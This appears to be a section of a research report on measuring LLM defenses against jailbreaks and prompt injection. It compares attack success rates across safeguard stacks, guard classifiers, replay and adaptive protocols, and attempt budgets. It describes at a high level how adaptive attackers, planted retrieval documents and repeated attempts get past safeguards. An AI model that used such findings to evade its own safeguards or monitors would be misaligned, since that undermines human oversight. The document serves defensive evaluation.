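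| Attacks | Vicuna, without | Vicuna, with | Llama 2, without | Llama 2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found against the bare model, run on both | 76 | 54 | 15 | 17 |
| Found against the aggregator, run on both | 74 | 60 | 42 | 53 |
| Found separately for each | 74 | 65 | 15 | 50 |

On Vicuna, the aggregator lowers the ASR by 22 points on attacks found against the bare model, 14 points on attacks found against the aggregator, and 9 points with separate attacks. A team that reuses attacks developed against an unprotected model will tend to overrate the next safeguard it adds, because those attacks were not developed to get past it.

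On Llama 2, separate searches for attacks produced an ASR 35 points higher with the aggregator than on the bare model, which makes the aggregator look harmful. Most of that gap comes from differences between the two sets of attacks. Those found against the aggregator also succeeded 42% of the time on the bare model, so the search against the bare model had missed many attacks that would have worked. That search also received less effort, because each search against a safeguard started from its final prompts. On identical attacks, the ASR was at most 11 points higher with the aggregator, which could be chance (p = 0.09).

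### What it means for two safeguards to share a weakness

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse:

| Quantity | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful request, with separate attacks on each safeguard | Can an attacker get the same requests past each safeguard? |
| Co-failure | The exact prompt | Do both safeguards miss the same input? |
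| Success against the assembled stack | Neither; the attacker targets the whole stack | What would an attacker achieve against the deployed system? |

Suppose an attacker can get all 100 requests past each of two safeguards, but only with prompts that the other safeguard would catch. Both safeguards are vulnerable on every request, but they never miss the same prompt. The formula given earlier for the joint miss rate depends on how often both safeguards miss the same prompt, so it shouldn't use a correlation measured by attacking each safeguard separately.

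Measuring shared vulnerability also requires a baseline, because some requests are easier to get past any defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on unprotected Vicuna and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three baseline estimates, so no pair measurably exceeded the baseline.

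Without this control, a correlation of 0.65 would have looked like evidence that the two safeguards share a weakness. The result doesn't show that they are independent, since all 15 correlations are far above zero, but it gives no reason to attribute the correlation to this particular pair. The control works poorly when attacks rarely succeed. On Llama 2, where about 15% of requests succeeded, its three estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

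Measurements of co-failure can also mislead. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1.00 on 800 shared attack prompts because neither blocked any of them, so both returned the bare model's answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the bare model on the same prompts, which reveals this problem.

The assembled stack did worse than tests of its parts suggested. When attacked separately, the six safeguards other than the guard classifier all failed on the same 47% of Vicuna's requests. An attacker targeting all six together succeeded on 57%. The best single safeguard had an ASR of 65%, so adding the other five lowered the ASR by about 7 points, less than half the 17 points expected from the separate tests.

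There was a similar gap on harmless requests. Tested individually, the seven safeguards caused refusals on 60 of 100 requests between them, but the assembled stack refused 83. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or its accompanying instructions, so combining the seven produced refusals that none of them caused alone.

### A classifier worth 71 points or 3

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the stack's safeguards on Vicuna, including the guard classifier that checks both prompts and answers, against two automated attackers that use different methods. One attacker evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the other evaluated 24.

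| Safeguard | ASR, 720-candidate attacker | ASR, 24-candidate attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |

The guard lowers the ASR by 71 points against the larger attacker but by only 3 against the smaller one, and the 3-point reduction can't be distinguished from zero. Budget can't explain why the guard let through more of the smaller attacker's prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard recognized the larger attacker's prompts as jailbreaks but mistook the smaller attacker's for harmless requests. The 3 points may still understate the guard's value if the search against it again had a head start over the search against the bare model.

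The instructions that encourage refusal did nothing against the larger attacker but were the best safeguard against the smaller one, which might well have beaten them with more attempts. On these results, a team that tested only with the larger attacker would have kept the guard and dropped the instructions, while a team that tested only with the smaller one would have done the reverse.

### A ranking that depends on the protocol

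In Lee and colleagues' control room, which of two models had the lower attack success rate (ASR) depended on the protocol. In the factorial experiment, which used new messages for each model, the ASR was 23.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the replay of 149 sessions mentioned earlier, it was 11.4% for GPT-5.4 mini and 8.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The replay gap is only 17 sessions against 13, well within chance. Unlike the factorial set, the replay set leaves out sessions with ambiguous scores and has none from normal operation with both guardrails and advisor, where GPT-5.4 mini's advantage was largest. The missing configuration doesn't explain the reversal, because reweighting the factorial results to match the replay's mix of configurations gives 26.6% for GPT-5.4 mini and 37.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

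The factorial experiment found a gap of almost 14 points over 574 sessions per model. That is more than three standard errors even after allowing for repeated strategies, so the attacker's luck with the new messages is a weak explanation. It is more likely that the attacker adapted, because an attacker who reads a model's reactions can exploit them, while a replayed message may not fit the current conversation.

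Replay can also be unfair to the model that the attacks were written for. Lee and colleagues generated some of the recorded sessions against a model they do not name, and warn that the set may favor attacks on that model's weaknesses. The model appears to have been GPT-5.4 mini, because in the configuration missing from the replay, the attack had clearly failed in every recorded session that survived the filters. That fits GPT-5.4 mini's ASR of 1.4% there much better than Claude Haiku 4.5's 43.1%.

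The replay covered two more models. A third of the sessions defeated at least one of the four models, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues call the models' weaknesses nearly disjoint, but the results would have been almost the same if the models had failed independently at the same rates, with about 37% of sessions defeating at least one model and none defeating all four. Lee and colleagues also calculate that a panel in which any model could veto an action would have stopped every recorded attack, but they treat this as an upper limit because nobody has attacked such a panel directly.

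### A filter that left nothing to measure

He also tried adaptive attacks on the building-regulations assistant, with one set of planted documents aimed at each of the three defense layers. Against the full defense, the ASR was zero for all three sets and for the original attack. The retrieval filter kept every planted passage from reaching the model because none of the documents was on its approved list. Rewriting the documents could not change that, so, as the thesis acknowledges, the experiment could not distinguish a good adaptive attack from a bad one.

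He then repeated the attacks with only the generation check on. The assistant answered 5 of 213 questions under the original attack, 17 under the attack aimed at the check, and 18 under the attack aimed at the retrieval filter, which was off. The increase from 5 to 17 therefore can't be attributed to targeting the check. With so few answers, the test also had little chance of detecting a stronger attack.

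The adaptive attacks were also weak. On the undefended assistant, their ASRs were 12.0%, 0.5% and 8.8%, all below the original attack's 15.7%. He had planned to let the attacker revise each document after seeing the checker's verdict but never connected that step, so he says the null result does not demonstrate robustness. Before using an adaptive attack in an ablation, a team can run it on the undefended system and count how many of its inputs reach the component under test.

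### Attacker effort as an experimental setting

An ASR from an adaptive test depends on how hard the attacker tried. Gros and Gleave (2026) held that effort roughly constant in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They tested whether models that grade other systems' answers are harder to fool when the untrusted answer is placed in a mock tool result, which models are supposed to trust least. An attack succeeds if it earns a good grade without a good answer.

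The study ran 18 independent attack searches for every combination of five prompt layouts, seven models and three grading tasks. Each search ran for seven rounds on 20 test items, and its best attack was then tried on 60 new items. That comes to about 3,600 calls to the grader per combination, or 378,000 for all 105.

Four of the layouts form a full factorial of two components, the mock tool result and a warning not to trust the answer. These are the average ASRs for GPT-5.4 grading school mathematics:

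| Layout | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the user's message | 43% | 2% |
| Answer in a mock tool result | 60% | 63% |

The warning lowers the ASR by 41 points in one layout and has no measurable effect in the other. The interaction, taken as the full difference between these two effects rather than half of it, is 44 points, with a standard error of about 15 if the searches are independent. Large interactions can therefore occur under adaptive attack too, and a factorial design can measure them if the team has the resources to run a separate search for every cell.

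Most of the noise comes from differences between searches. In the layout with a 43% ASR, the standard deviation across the 18 searches was 42 points, whereas testing each attack on only 60 items would account for at most 6 or 7 points. Extra test items would barely improve the estimate, so a team with spare budget should run more searches. The unit of analysis should be the search rather than the single attack.

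Gros and Gleave report the 75th percentile as well as the average over searches, because a determined attacker would keep the best result rather than a typical one. For GPT-5.4 on this task, the 75th percentile was 97% with the mock tool result and no warning, and 0% with the warning in the ordinary layout. They claim only a relative ordering of layouts, because a stronger attacker might change the order or defeat every layout.

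### More tries, different credit

The number of tries allowed per goal is part of the effort. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then:

Chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to criticize a comparison between an attack method that had one try and another that had 392. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

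Two configurations with the same single-try ASR can also differ greatly after many tries. Suppose both have a single-try ASR of 20%. In one, a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, so the ASR stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. In the other, every goal has a 20% chance on each try, so the ASR reaches about 99% after 20 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this on Llama 2. Over most of the range they tested, raising the temperature left the single-try ASR near 20% but increased the share of goals that succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

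Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results by number of attempts. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, VentureBeat gives an ASR of 17.8% after one attempt without safeguards. After 200 attempts, it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore lowered ASR by 21.5 points at 200 attempts, but could not have lowered it by more than 17.8 points at one. Attacks also succeeded far less often in some scenarios than in others, since a uniform 17.8% chance per attempt would have produced a success in practically every scenario within 200 attempts.

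When every configuration eventually fails, the time to first failure is more informative than the final ASR. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect its own secrets eventually leaked. An output filter written in ordinary code had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also disclosed everything, but took longer.

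An adaptive attack can also do worse than a fixed one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, sometimes reports a lower ASR than a standard fixed attack, partly because its attacker must write new text and cannot reuse the attacks it started from. An attacker with more attempts or better feedback might still succeed, according to the paper's discussion. To measure the worst case, a team should let the attacker keep any fixed attack that works.

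### Setting and reporting the budget

A team should fix the attacker's budget before the experiment and publish it with the results. The choices made by Gros and Gleave show what such a record can contain:

| Setting | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Three language models, none of them among the models tested |
| Independent searches | Six per attacker, 18 in total |
| Rounds per search | Seven |
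| Feedback after each round | The ASR and a few sample outputs |
| Items used during the search | 20 |
| Items used for the final measurement | 60, none used in the search |
| Attack kept | The best from each search |

The record should also state what the attacker knows about the defenses and where each search starts. If searches against the full stack start from prompts found in an earlier search, the search against the bare system needs the same extra effort. The team can limit effort by number of attempts or by spending. Each attempt costs more against a slow configuration, so equal spending gives the attacker fewer attempts there. The team should choose whichever limit a real attacker would reach first.

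After the searches, the team can pool all the attacks and replay them on every configuration, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did. Replaying takes little compute compared with the searches, and it restores the paired comparison. It also shows when a search stopped too early, as it did for the bare Llama 2. For each configuration, the team can then report the highest ASR that any pooled attack achieves, measured on new goals. This is a fairer estimate than the result of that configuration's own search.

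Few teams can run a separate attack search for every combination of ten components. To measure how much one component contributes, they need to search against only two configurations, the intended stack with the component and without it. They can screen the other configurations by replaying existing attacks, provided those attacks come from searches against several configurations and from more than one kind of attacker. Attacks developed only against the bare model would overstate the value of safeguards that an adaptive attacker can easily get around.

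When an attacker finds no successful attack, the report should state the search budget alongside the result. All 300 attempts against the seven-safeguard stack on Llama 2 failed, and Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack found within the stated search budget, rather than as an ASR of zero.
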